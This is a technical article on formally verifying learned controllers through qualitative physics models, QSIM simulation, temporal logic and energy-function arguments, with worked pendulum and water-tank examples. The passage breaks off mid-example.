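# Qualitative physical models as a route to verifying learned controllers

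## The verification problem and its vocabulary

A learned controller is a trained program, usually a neural network, that maps measurements from a machine to commands for that machine. Engineers adjust the program's internal numbers until the machine behaves well in training, rather than writing out its rule by hand. Verifying the controller means proving mathematically that the machine will meet a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers. One way to prove this starts with a coarse description of the physics that uses signs, ordered values, rising or falling relations and numerical ranges instead of exact equations.

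The usual small example is the inverted pendulum, a weight at the top of a rod that turns about a pivot at its base. The rod falls over unless a motor at the pivot pushes it back. A neural network sets the motor's push based on the rod's angle from upright and how fast it is turning. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) start the rod within 20° of upright, turning at no more than 20° per second, and require that it never fall, which they define as tilting as far as 90° or turning as fast as 90° per second. They chose the example because Segway transporters and drones pose the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

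A proof that the network always succeeds would have to cover every permitted combination of angle and speed, of which there are infinitely many, and hold at every later moment, with no time limit. It would also have to be about the commands this particular network produces, rather than those a sensible controller would produce.

### Plant, controller and property

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. For the pendulum, the plant model is a single equation of motion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, give it as

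θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − c θ̇) / (mL²)

where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the turning speed and θ̈ the rate at which that speed changes. T is the motor's torque, m the mass, L the length of the rod, g the strength of gravity and c the friction. With the competition's values (m and L both 0.5, g equal to 1, no friction) the equation shrinks to θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T. Gravity supplies the term 2 sin θ, which tips a leaning rod further over and grows with the lean until the rod is horizontal. At a lean of one radian, about 57°, it comes to 1.68, so the motor must push back with a torque of more than 0.21 to slow a fall.

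The controller in this benchmark is small. *OVERT* (2021), a paper on one verification algorithm, lists a version with two inputs, two layers of 25 artificial neurons and one output, with 751 adjustable numbers in total. The network was trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to reproduce good commands that an optimal-control program had computed for many states. Matching those commands closely does not guarantee good commands for the states in between.

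The closed loop is the plant and controller acting on each other. A proof about the network alone would not settle whether the pendulum falls, since a command that looks reasonable in one state may move the rod into another where the network responds badly. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, also points out that the network's output at one step affects its input at the next, so any looseness in an estimate of the output feeds back and grows.

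The pendulum moves continuously, while the network takes a measurement, computes a command and holds that command fixed until its next measurement. The time between commands, called the control period, is 0.05 seconds in the competition. In that time, a rod turning at 0.2 radians per second moves about 0.01 radians with no new correction. The loop is therefore a hybrid system, meaning one that evolves smoothly and also switches or jumps at particular moments.

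A property is the requirement to be proved. Most properties in this field specify a bad set of states that the closed loop must avoid, or a good set that it must reach, and when this must hold. In the competition, for example, the rod starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, at rest or already falling outward at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second later, its angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian, and the property requires nothing after that. The controller therefore has ten control periods to bring the rod back inside one radian, and for ten more it must keep the rod there without letting it swing past upright. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) poses nearly the same task purely as avoidance, where no state is bad before step ten and every state outside the permitted range is bad from step ten to step twenty.

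Zhu and colleagues require that the pendulum never fall. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) uses their pendulum but tests a much weaker property, that no permitted starting state leads to an unsafe one within K steps. A controller with this property could still fail at step K + 1. Removing the step limit requires an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop cannot leave once inside.

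### Why a million successful runs are not a proof

Suppose an engineer simulates the pendulum from a million randomly chosen starting states and it stays up every time. If the true chance of failure per run is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. For a controller that fails on average once in a million runs, there is about a 37% chance of seeing no failures in a million runs. The engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly three in a million, but not that the controller never fails.

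*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that random testing needs at least 1/ε trials before one can be confident that a failure rate is below ε. Its example is a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The firm would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles before it had reasonable grounds to sell the car.

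The problem also appears in experiments. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using about 300,000 training episodes for each. After training, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a tester who ran 10,000 episodes would see no falls about nine times in ten, and one who ran 300,000 would still see none more than 6% of the time.

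Testers can find failures faster by predicting which starting positions are dangerous than by drawing them at random. Uesato and colleagues made such predictions using records from earlier, clumsier versions of each humanoid, and in the median case they found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing needed. Anyone checking a controller should probably try such a search before attempting a proof, but a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. The textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, treats failure search and formal proof as parts of one discipline that produce different results.

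A million tests laid out as a grid over the competition's starting states would put neighbouring angles less than 0.0002 radians apart, but every state between the grid points would remain untested. To conclude anything about those states, one needs an argument that nearby starts lead to nearby outcomes, with a bound on how far the outcomes can separate. With that bound, the argument is a proof, and the tests are only part of it.

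### Over-approximation and the three verdicts

A verification tool can run whole sets of states forward instead of single states. It starts with all permitted starting states, computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could occupy one control period later, and repeats the step from that set. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), a tutorial on the technique, notes that this computation can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations.

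The exact set of possible states, the reachable set, usually has a shape too complicated to compute. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour the model allows and possibly some that it does not. Suppose that at some moment the pendulum's true range of angles is 0.3 to 0.9 radians, and the bad set begins above 1. A tool that computes the range 0.2 to 0.95 proves safety at that moment, because the computed range contains the true one and does not touch the bad set. A cruder tool might compute 0.2 to 1.1, which overlaps the bad set only at angles the pendulum never reaches. The tool cannot distinguish this overlap from real danger, so an over-approximation that overlaps the bad set does not by itself prove that the system is unsafe.

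The same reasoning can show that the model reaches a good set. If the whole over-approximation lies inside the good set at the required time, every real behaviour of the model does too. If part of it lies outside, the check is inconclusive.

A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the model can violate it. This is a demanding mathematical requirement that extends even to how the computer rounds numbers. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that returned "don't know" for every question would be sound. In practice, the usefulness of a sound method depends on how often and how quickly it reaches a definite answer.

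Tools in the competition return one of three verdicts:

- Verified: the tool has proved the property for every permitted starting state.
- Falsified: the tool has found a violation, in the form of at least one permitted start from which the closed loop breaks the property.
- Unknown: the tool has neither a proof nor a violation.

A result of "falsified" requires ruling out numerical error. An ordinary simulation advances the equation in small steps with rounded numbers, so a run that appears to just enter the bad set may not actually enter it. CORA, one of the competing tools, tries random simulations first. According to Sasaki and colleagues, when a run violates the property, CORA computes that run again with guaranteed bounds before it reports the property as falsified. A result of "unknown" may reflect the limits of the tool as much as the behavior of the controller. The closed loop may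 be safe but the bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be unsafe in a case that no search has yet found.

### A proof concerns a model

All three verdicts apply to equations rather than physical machines. The competition's pendulum has no friction and a gravity of 1, unlike any pendulum in a laboratory. Zhu and colleagues replace the sine in the equation of motion with a polynomial and advance the state by a standard step-by-step approximation. Such simplifications make proofs possible, but a proof transfers to a real machine only as far as the machine behaves as the model allows. Everett remarks that the models engineers design with usually differ from the systems they deploy.

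*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined controllers for a walking robot that were trained inside a neural-network simulator, which had itself been trained on recorded motion. In the simplest kind of simulator rebuilt for the audit, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same controllers fell in all 80 episodes when they ran in physics. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the simulator had no examples of falling to learn from, and training had steered the controllers toward situations where the simulator erred in their favour. A proof that the robot stays up in that simulator could therefore have been correct without showing that it stays up in physics.

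Even a carefully written model excludes whatever the modeller did not put into it. Kuipers (2001) calls this the closed-world assumption in *Qualitative Simulation*. If the model omits a loose bearing or a passer-by who knocks the rod, a proof based on that model does not cover them.

### Two traditions, and what each leaves out

Every model omits something, so choosing what to omit is a large part of building one. Researchers in two traditions made that choice differently.

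Qualitative reasoning developed within artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown published a qualitative physics in 1984, and Kenneth Forbus published a theory of physical processes in the same volume of the same journal. Benjamin Kuipers published a method of qualitative simulation in 1986. They wanted programs to reason about tanks and circuits much as an engineer does before any numbers are available. A model in this style, which Kuipers calls a qualitative differential equation, records the direction in which each quantity is changing, its position relative to landmarks such as "empty" and "full", and relations such as "the more water in the tank, the faster it drains". It omits the numbers and the exact form of the relations, so one model covers every tank that fits the description, whatever its size or shape. Kuipers's method is guaranteed to list every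 behaviour that any such tank could show, and it deletes a candidate only after proving it inconsistent. The list may still contain spurious behaviours, which no real tank could produce. Like any over-approximation, it can therefore establish that something always happens, but not that something can happen.

Hybrid-systems verification came out of computer science in the 1990s, when researchers wanted to extend their methods for checking programs with a finite number of states to programs that control physical processes. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, in *The Algorithmic Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, described such a system as a discrete program in an analog environment. They modelled it as a finite set of modes, each with a law for how the continuous variables evolve. This tradition keeps numerical values but simplifies the motion. For verification, Alur and colleagues allowed only paths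 made of straight pieces, and the standard model treats a switch between modes as instantaneous. These simplifications let a computer calculate with entire sets of states at once. Some questions remain undecidable even for simple classes of system, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, sorted the classes by which questions an algorithm can answer. In 2018, a handbook chapter by Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, covered computing with sets of reachable states in its own section, beside the results on decidability.

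Qualitative models can cover a whole family of machines whose exact equations are unknown, but a model made only of signs is little help in analysing a neural network, which is defined by exact numbers. Hybrid-systems tools can analyse those numbers, but they need a numerical model of the plant. Combining the two traditions raises the question of how much of a learned controller's behaviour follows from a coarse model of the physics.

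Signs alone show that if a pendulum's rod leans to the right and is turning to the right, a motor that also pushes right will make it fall faster than gravity would. This is true of every inverted pendulum. Determining whether a given push to the left is strong enough to slow the fall requires ranges for the physical quantities. If g/L is at most 2.2 and 1/(mL²) is at least 7, then at a lean of one radian any opposing torque above 0.27 slows an outward fall, with any amount of ordinary friction. Whether the rod stops before it reaches the horizontal also depends on how long the push lasts and how fast the rod was already moving. Whether the network commands that much torque in every such state depends on its 751 numbers, which are not part of the physical model.

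## Describing a machine by signs, landmarks and monotonic relations

A computer can carry out arguments like the one about the leaning pendulum if someone writes the physics in a form it can process, such as a qualitative differential equation (QDE). The usual first example is a tank with water running in at the top and draining through a hole at the bottom. One quantity, the amount of water, fixes the state of the tank, whereas a pendulum needs two.

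### Writing the model

The modeller starts by listing the variables. For the tank, these are the amount of water, the inflow, the outflow and the net flow (inflow minus outflow). The net flow is a separate variable because a QDE contains only elementary relations between a few variables, so every intermediate result in an equation becomes a variable.

Each variable then gets an ordered list of landmarks. The amount has 0, "full" and infinity. "Full" needs no number, since only its place in the order matters. The net flow has minus infinity, 0 and infinity, because what matters is its sign.

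Next come the constraints. Kuipers uses four for this tank:

- The outflow increases with the amount, and is zero when the amount is zero.
- The inflow is the sum of the net flow and the outflow.
- The net flow is the rate at which the amount changes.
- The inflow is constant.

The standard notation for the relation between amount and outflow is M+(amount, outflow). M+ is the set of smooth functions whose slope is positive everywhere, except possibly at the ends of their range of inputs. The constraint requires some function in this set to link the two quantities, but doesn't specify which function.

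At any moment, each variable has a qualitative value made up of a magnitude and a direction of change. The magnitude is either a landmark or the interval between two neighbouring landmarks, and the direction is rising, steady or falling. For example, the temperature of water warming on a stove is "between freezing and boiling, rising".

Finally, the modeller specifies some of the starting values, and the constraints determine the others. Suppose the tank is empty and the inflow is positive. The outflow is then zero, so the net flow is positive and the amount is rising. The outflow is therefore rising too, and because the inflow is constant, the net flow is falling.

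An engineer who already has an ordinary differential equation can translate it into a QDE. Kuipers proved in 1986 that any such equation built from sums, products, negation and functions of nonzero slope breaks down into constraints of this kind, and that all its well-behaved solutions satisfy them. De Jong (2004) points out in *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems* that more often there is no equation to translate. The modeller then writes the QDE directly from the available qualitative information.

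### From one state to the next

Kuipers's algorithm, QSIM, takes a qualitative differential equation (QDE) and a starting state and computes the states that could follow. It divides time into instants at which some qualitative value changes and the intervals between them. Within an interval, the real quantities change but their qualitative values stay the same.

QSIM first lists the changes that continuity permits for each variable separately. A quantity cannot pass from below a landmark to above it without being equal to it at some instant. QSIM also assumes that rates of change are continuous, so a quantity cannot switch from rising to falling without being steady for at least an instant. These two facts leave at most four possibilities for any variable at each step. *Abstract Simulation of Reaction Networks* (2026) uses the same idea to build a graph of possible transitions for chemical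 systems from continuity and the sign of each rate of change.

Take the tank a little after the start, with the amount between 0 and full and rising, and the net flow positive and falling. At the next instant the amount could:

- reach full while still rising
- reach full and stop there
- stop at some level below full
- carry on as before.

The net flow could also change in four ways. It could reach zero while still falling, reach zero and stop falling, stop falling at some positive value, or keep falling while still positive. Together, that makes 16 combinations.

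QSIM then deletes the combinations that violate a constraint. If the net flow is zero, the amount is steady, so the outflow is steady and the net flow must be too. This rules out a net flow that reaches zero while still falling. If the net flow is positive, the amount and the outflow are rising, so the net flow must be falling and cannot become steady at a positive value. Four combinations survive, and QSIM drops the one in which nothing changes, since the current state already describes it.

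Three possibilities remain: the water reaches the brim and overflows, settles below the brim, or settles exactly at it. The QDE does not determine which occurs, because it does not specify whether the inflow is large compared with what the hole can drain. In the two cases where the water settles, the "next instant" may lie at infinity, which is how QSIM represents a level that approaches its final value without reaching it.

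In a larger model, QSIM repeats these steps from each surviving state, building a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one possible behaviour. A branch ends when every variable is steady, when the state leaves the range where the model applies, or when the state exactly repeats an earlier one, which makes the behaviour a cycle.

### What the tree guarantees

The Guaranteed Coverage Theorem makes the tree useful for verification. If QSIM produces a complete tree from a QDE and a starting state, every real system that fits both follows one of the behaviours in the tree. This holds because neither of the two stages just described can discard a real behaviour. The tree may also contain spurious behaviours, so an undesirable branch does not by itself prove that a real system can behave that way. *Proving properties of continuous systems* (Shults and Kuipers, 1997) states the theorem formally,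 with two conditions that matter in practice.

The quantities in a qualitative model must be what Kuipers calls reasonable functions of time. Their rate of change must be continuous, and they may change direction only finitely often in any bounded stretch of time. The function t² sin(1/t) doesn't qualify, because it oscillates infinitely often as t approaches zero. Most physical quantities qualify, but a command that jumps at every control period does not, so the modeller has to treat each jump as a move into a new state or model.

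The other condition is that the tree must be closed, meaning that every branch has ended in one of the three ways listed above. QSIM can run forever, and if someone stops it early, the unfinished tree may be missing some real behaviours, according to *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge*, a set of slides on the algorithm. Kuipers and the control theorist Karl Åström analysed one controller with 17 predicted behaviours, five of which never came to rest. They could show that the controller had no remaining error whenever it came to rest, but they could not show from that tree that it would always come to rest.

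A theorem about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it or in the models given to that program. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) checked for such mistakes in a newer simulator, which follows de Kleer and Brown's style of qualitative physics. It compared 72 numerical simulations of 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal devices with what the qualitative simulator allowed, and found no contradictions in 341 distinct observed situations. It also tested how well nine language models could answer questions about the same devices without running the simulator. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 76.1% right on the simplest quarter of the questions and 38.0% on the most complex. Running the algorithm is therefore a better way to get a guarantee than asking a model of that generation what the algorithm would find.

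### A controller for the water tank

The tank so far had a fixed hole. Kuipers and Åström (1994), in *The Composition and Validation of Heterogeneous Control Laws*, gave it an adjustable drain and a controller, and asked whether the controller would always bring the water back to a normal level. The amount of water x changes according to

x' = q − u · p(x)

where x' is the rate of change of x, q is the inflow, u is the area of the drain opening and p(x) is the effect of water pressure at the drain. All the designer knows about p is that it increases with x. The exact function depends on the shape of the tank.

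The controller blends three rules. When the level is Low, it closes the drain, so u = 0. When the level is Normal, it sets u_n(x) = k(x − x_s) + u_s, which opens the drain wider as the water rises above the target level x_s. Here k is the change in drain opening per unit change in water level, and u_s is the opening that holds the water at the target when the inflow is nominal. When the level is High, the controller opens the drain fully, so u = u_max.

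In the numerical example, the tank holds 1,000 litres, the nominal inflow is 100 litres a minute and the target is 700 litres. Up to 600 litres only the Low rule applies, from 650 to 750 only the Normal rule, and from 800 only the High rule. Between 600 and 650, and again between 750 and 800, the controller uses a weighted average of the two neighbouring rules, and the weight shifts smoothly from one to the other as the level rises. If l, n and h are the weights of the three rules, which always add up to 1, the opening is

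u(x) = l(x) · 0 + n(x) · u_n(x) + h(x) · u_max

Nothing in the proof depends on the exact shape of the weights, only on where they begin and end.

Because the weights add up to 1, the rate of change of the water under the blend is the same weighted average of the rates under the separate rules:

x' = l · q + n · (q − u_n(x) · p(x)) + h · (q − u_max · p(x))

If two rules each make the water rise at a given level, any blend of them does too. We therefore only need to find which way the water moves under each rule alone, at the levels where that rule has any weight.

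| Rule | Levels where it has weight | x' under this rule alone | Direction required | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 650 | q | rising | q > 0 |
| Normal | 600 to 800 | q − u_n(x) · p(x) | rising up to 650, falling from 750 | q_b < q < q_c |
| High | above 750 | q − u_max · p(x) | falling | q < u_max · p(750) |

Here q_b is the inflow at which the Normal rule would hold the water steady at 650 litres, and q_c is the inflow at which it would do so at 750 litres. Under the Normal rule, the opening and the pressure both increase with the level, so the outflow does too. An inflow between q_b and q_c is therefore greater than the outflow at 650 litres and less than the outflow at 750, so the water has a resting level between those two levels.

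For the High rule, the pressure is lowest at the bottom of the range, 750 litres. If the fully open drain can outpace the inflow there, it can do so at every higher level. The drain must therefore satisfy

u_max > q / p(750)

for the largest inflow the designer wants to handle. Kuipers and Åström set u_max to 50, so at the nominal inflow the condition holds if p(750) is above 2, and at twice that inflow if it is above 4. If the drain is too narrow, the water may come to rest at a High level or overflow.

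When all the conditions hold, the water level rises whenever it is below 650 litres and falls whenever it is above 750. With a constant inflow, its rate of change is never zero in either range, including at the endpoints, so it reaches the Normal region in finite time. The only possible transitions between regions are from Low to Normal and from High to Normal, so the level stays in the Normal region once it gets there.

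A wide drain alone doesn't guarantee this. If the inflow is above q_c but the fully open drain can outpace it, the level falls out of the High region. At 750 litres, however, the Normal rule lets out too little water, so the level settles between 750 and 800. If the inflow is below q_c and the drain can open as wide as the Normal rule requires at 750 litres, the condition on u_max holds automatically.

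The range from q_b to q_c is narrow in the example. Kuipers and Åström chose k so that the Normal rule would close the drain at zero litres, which makes the opening proportional to the level. At 700 litres the outflow is 100 litres a minute. At 750 the opening is 750/700 times as wide and the pressure is higher, so the outflow is more than 107. For the same reasons, it is less than 93 at 650. The proof therefore covers any steady inflow from 93 to 107 litres a minute, whatever the shape of the tank. If p is a square-root function, as it is in a tank with straight sides, the range widens only to about 90 to 111. In their simulations, Kuipers and Åström varied the inflow between 0, 100 and 200, which goes well outside the range the proof covers.

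The designer can use the same inequalities to work out how to widen the range, without knowing p. If k is 14 times as large, the Normal rule closes the drain at 650 litres and opens it to twice its nominal width at 750. Then q_b is zero and, if the drain can open that far, q_c is above 200, so the proof covers every inflow from just above zero to 200 litres a minute.

There is also a way to analyse the blended rule as a whole. Between 750 and 800 litres, the weight that the Normal rule loses goes to the High rule, so n' = −h', where the dash now means the rate of change with the level x. The slope of the blended opening is then

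u' = n · u_n' + h' · (u_max − u_n)

Neither term is negative as long as u_n never exceeds u_max, so the opening never narrows as the water rises. *The Composition of Heterogeneous Control Laws* (Kuipers and Åström, 1991), an earlier version of the work, shows that the same holds even where all three rules overlap, provided the Normal rule's opening is always at least as wide as the Low rule's and never wider than the High rule's. The outflow therefore increases with the level and equals a given inflow at one level at most. Above that level, more water flows out than in, and below it, less does, so the level is stable. This argument also covers inflows outside the range from q_b to q_c, but it doesn't show that the resting level is in the Normal region.

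Kuipers and Åström automated part of the first analysis. QSIM found 3 possible behaviours under the Low rule, 34 under the Normal rule and 21 under the High rule, and a program that checks statements about time confirmed the required directions on every branch. When a condition on the inflow was missing, the check failed, so they knew that the model needed another condition but not which one. They found the conditions and combined the three results by hand.

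The tank is an easy case because a single quantity describes its state. Kuipers and Åström note that if the controller also adjusts u_s slowly, as many industrial controllers do, the system has two changing quantities and the argument about increasing functions no longer applies directly. They suggest treating the slow adjustment and the fast motion of the water as separate problems.

### Choosing what to include

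A value is worth including as a landmark if the physics or the controller changes there, or if the property to be proved refers to it. The levels 600, 650, 750 and 800 litres are landmarks because the controller's rule changes at them, and the target level is one because the designer cares whether the water settles near it.

A model with too few landmarks can miss the distinction a proof depends on. Kuipers's 1986 example is a weight bouncing on a spring. If zero is the only landmark for its position and speed, each bounce goes through the same sequence of signs whether the oscillation is growing, shrinking or steady. QSIM avoids this by creating landmarks as it runs. It records the highest speed in one cycle as a landmark and compares the next cycle with it. A controller meant to damp a swinging load works only if the oscillation shrinks, so a proof that it works needs this distinction.

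Each added landmark also complicates the simulation, because QSIM has to order the event of reaching it relative to other events. De Jong describes one tank that feeds two others. The model doesn't determine which lower tank settles first, so QSIM creates separate branches for the left one first, the right one first, and both together. Three events whose order is open can occur in 13 orders, counting ties, and five in 541. Adding a "half full" landmark to each lower tank increases the number of branches, even if nobody cares when either tank is half full.

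Adding components has a similar effect. In tests reported in *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge*, QSIM took 0.2 seconds to simulate two tanks, one draining into the next, and 806 seconds to simulate a chain of nine, so each extra tank roughly tripled the time. A version that simulated the tanks separately and then combined the results took about 12 seconds for nine. QSIM can also branch needlessly on a variable whose direction of change the model doesn't determine, because it has to allow for every possible sequence of rising, steady and falling. Later versions detect this and merge the branches.

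The modeller must also decide which relations to leave unspecified. Leaving p as "some increasing function" let one proof cover tanks of every shape, but it also meant the proof could not establish how many minutes the water takes to return to normal. Leaving the inflow unspecified would have made a proof impossible, because some inflows overflow the tank.

Finding the right level of detail can take several attempts. Kuipers and Åström also analysed a chemical reactor in which heating increases the yield up to a point and then reduces it. The reactor has three changing quantities, and they report that finding a description simple enough for QSIM took some effort. They eventually assumed that the reaction is always close to equilibrium. QSIM then returned small trees, and on every branch the reactor settled either at its target or near its maximum yield. The result therefore applies to a real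 reactor only if its chemistry settles quickly compared with the changes the controller makes.

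## Deriving the conditions a learned controller must meet

To prove a property from a closed QSIM tree, an engineer needs a precise way to state the property and a program that checks the statement against the tree. Shults and Kuipers built such a program, called TL. A tree cannot settle some properties, such as whether a damped pendulum comes to rest. An energy argument can settle that one, and it also yields conditions that an engineer can check on a neural network.

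### Statements about every behaviour

TL accepts statements in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the order of events. "Always p" means that p holds in every state along a behaviour, and "eventually p" means that it holds in at least one. "Necessarily" means along every behaviour that starts from a given state, and "possibly" means along at least one. The requirement that a water tank end up in its Normal region and stay there becomes "necessarily, eventually always Normal". In TL, "eventually" also covers a value the system only approaches as time goes to infinity, so an engineer who needs the event within a finite time has to add that to the statement.

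By the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem, every real system that fits the model follows some path in a closed tree, so a "necessarily" statement that holds on the tree holds for all of those systems. A "possibly" statement needs only one path to be true, and that path may be spurious. Shults and Kuipers therefore limit their main theorem to statements that contain no "possibly" after every "not" has been moved inwards as far as it will go. Moving a "not" inwards can turn "necessarily" into "possibly", as when "not necessarily always safe" becomes "possibly, eventually unsafe".

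A "possibly" statement does transfer if someone shows separately that every path in the tree belongs to a real system. Even then, it proves only that some system fitting the model behaves that way, and the engineer may be building a different one. For the same reason, a failed "necessarily" check usually means "unknown" rather than "falsified".

Shults and Kuipers tried TL on a weight attached to a frictionless spring. The model specified only that the spring's force increases with the displacement. With one extra landmark for the position, QSIM returned three behaviours, in which the swing falls short of the landmark, just reaches it or passes it. TL confirmed that on every path the weight never comes to rest and crosses the midpoint in both directions infinitely often. The result holds for every spring that fits the description, including those whose force is not proportional to the displacement.

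The same tree contains paths on which the weight passes the landmark in one cycle and falls short of it in the next. A frictionless spring cannot do this because it would have to lose energy. These spurious paths do not affect the "necessarily" results, but a query to TL about whether such motion is possible would wrongly return yes. Removing the extra landmark leaves a single behaviour and no spurious paths.

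Adding friction changes the answers. The tree then contains one behaviour in which the weight keeps oscillating and two in which it stops oscillating and settles from one side or the other. TL found that the weight could keep moving forever, so this tree can't prove that a damped spring settles. Shults and Kuipers got a closed tree only by telling QSIM not to create new landmarks. In its normal mode, QSIM never finishes this example.

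Numerical ranges can make a tree much more informative. In a third example, three billiard balls move at constant speeds, and a model that uses only signs allows 55 behaviours. When Shults and Kuipers fixed the speeds of balls A and B and limited the speed of ball C to a range, three behaviours remained. They then used TL to prove that A and C never collide, and that B and C can collide only at 0.5 seconds.

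### Turning a failed check into a condition

When a check failed on their water tank, Kuipers and Åström had to work out the missing condition by hand. In *Control of Hybrid Systems using Qualitative Simulation*, Brajnik and Clancy (1997) automated part of that work with TeQSIM, a program that uses temporal-logic statements to restrict what QSIM simulates.

The example is a lake behind a dam with one floodgate, based on data from Lake Travis in Texas. The forecast is a sudden rise in inflow. The lake must not overflow or run too low, and the flow downstream must stay below a limit. TeQSIM found three behaviours if the gate is left alone, two of which end in an overflow.

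The user then proposed opening the gate once before the overflow. TeQSIM simulated only the behaviours in which the lake still overflowed, and in all of those with an opening of at least 3 feet, the gate opened after day 11.2. Opening the gate by 3 feet or more before then therefore guarantees that the lake doesn't overflow. A further round ruled out openings of 6 feet or more because they could send too much water downstream. The resulting condition is to open the gate by 3, 4 or 5 feet within 11.2 days.

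Any controller that meets this condition is safe under the model, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it. The user still had to suggest the action, and Brajnik and Clancy had not yet implemented a way to generate plans automatically.

### Three regions for a pendulum

Kuipers and Ramamoorthy (2002), in *Qualitative Modeling and Heterogeneous Control of Global System Behavior*, derived conditions of this kind for a pendulum that can swing all the way round. Their model is

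φ'' + f(φ') − k sin φ + u = 0

where φ is the angle from upright, φ' the turning speed and φ'' its rate of change. Friction is f, an unspecified increasing function that is zero at zero speed. Gravity contributes k sin φ. The controller chooses u, the acceleration that the motor produces, which counts as positive when it pushes towards negative angles. The competition's pendulum is the frictionless case with k = 2 and u = −8T.

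In their example, k is 10 and u can be at most 4, so the motor is too weak to lift a hanging rod directly. It has to swing the rod higher and higher until it comes close to upright. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy divide the job using the quantity

s = v²/2 − k(1 − cos φ)

where v stands for the turning speed φ'. This is the rod's energy compared with that of a rod standing upright at rest.

| Region | Where it applies | What the motor must do | Result |
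|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | near upright and slow | act like a spring with damping | the rod settles upright |
| Pump | elsewhere, with s below 0 | push along with the motion, harder than friction resists it | s rises |
| Spin | elsewhere, with s above 0 | push against the motion | s falls |

Differentiating s and substituting the equation of motion gives s' = −v f(v) − v u. The gravity terms cancel, so only friction and the motor change s. Pumping raises a negative s towards zero, and braking lowers a positive s towards zero. The states with s = 0 form a curve that passes through "upright and at rest", so the rod follows it into the Balance region. The one exception is a rod hanging exactly at rest, because the Pump rule produces no push at zero speed, but any small disturbance gets it moving.

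The formula for s' holds for any u, including the output of a network that reads both the angle and the speed. A network would usually pass gradually from pumping to braking as s crosses zero. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy's controller switched abruptly, which made the motor's command jump rapidly back and forth. They found that turning the motor off in a narrow band around s = 0 stopped the jumping and left the motion almost unchanged.

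### Why a damped spring settles

In the Balance region, the motor's push has to make the pendulum behave like a damped spring,

x'' + f(x') + g(x) = 0

where g is the spring force. Kuipers and Ramamoorthy's lemma requires f to increase through zero and g(x) to have the same sign as x, so that the force always pulls back towards the middle. Every motion that stays within the region where these conditions hold then settles at x = 0. This is the result that the damped-spring tree could not provide.

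Their proof has a mistake. They replace f and g with straight lines near zero and infer that the slope of g at zero must be positive because g(x) has the sign of x. The function g(x) = x³ is a counterexample, since it has the sign of x but its slope at zero is zero. The straight-line version of such a spring has no restoring force, so it doesn't determine whether the real spring settles.

The lemma is still true, because they also give an energy function that does not depend on the slope:

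V = v²/2 + ∫₀ˣ g(s) ds

The integral is the energy stored in the spring. V is zero when the weight is at rest in the middle and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is −v f(v), which is negative whenever the weight is moving, so V can stop falling only when the weight is still. Unless the weight is in the middle, the spring then sets it moving again and V continues to fall.

LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard theorem about such energy functions, turns this into a proof for any motion that stays within a bounded region where the conditions hold. *Controller Synthesis using Qualitative Models and Constraints* (Ramamoorthy and Kuipers, 2004) restated the lemma using only the energy function and weakened the condition on friction to require only that it oppose the motion.

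### Two conditions on a neural network

Kuipers and Ramamoorthy's balancing rule is the sum of one function of the angle and another of the speed, and both functions are smooth. A neural network combines its inputs into a single output u(φ, v), which may not split into such a sum. If it is built from ReLU neurons, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, its output also has corners. The energy argument can be extended to cover such networks. Two conditions are sufficient:

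- Sign condition: u(φ, 0) − k sin φ has the same sign as φ. When the rod is leaning and still, the motor pushes it back harder than gravity pulls it over.
- Speed condition: u(φ, v) never decreases as v increases. If the rod is moving outward faster, the motor pushes back at least as hard.

To see why, define

V = v²/2 + ∫₀^φ (u(s, 0) − k sin s) ds

The sign condition makes the integral positive on both sides of upright. Differentiating V and substituting v' = k sin φ − f(v) − u(φ, v) gives

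V' = −v f(v) − v (u(φ, v) − u(φ, 0))

Friction makes the first term negative whenever the rod is moving. Under the speed condition, u(φ, v) − u(φ, 0) never has the opposite sign to v, so the second term cannot raise V. If the rod stops away from upright, the sign condition ensures that it starts moving again. Any motion that stays within a bounded region where both conditions hold therefore ends with the rod upright and at rest. *Negative Imaginary Neural ODEs* (2025) combines an energy function with LaSalle's principle in a similar way, for neural controllers whose internal states change over time.

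The speed condition is stricter than necessary. If friction is at least c·v in size, the network's output may decrease with speed, as long as its slope stays above −c.

The sign condition also requires u(0, 0) to be exactly zero, which is unlikely in a trained network. Suppose k is 2 and the network's output near upright is 4φ + 0.02. The rod then balances where 4φ + 0.02 equals 2 sin φ, about 0.01 radians (0.6°) from vertical. The argument still holds if V is measured from that angle and u(φ, 0) − k sin φ is negative below it and positive above it. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) avoids the offset in its pendulum example by assuming a network without biases, the constants that neurons normally add to their inputs.

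### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows what the conditions guarantee. Let k be 2, let the motor's limit be 1, and let
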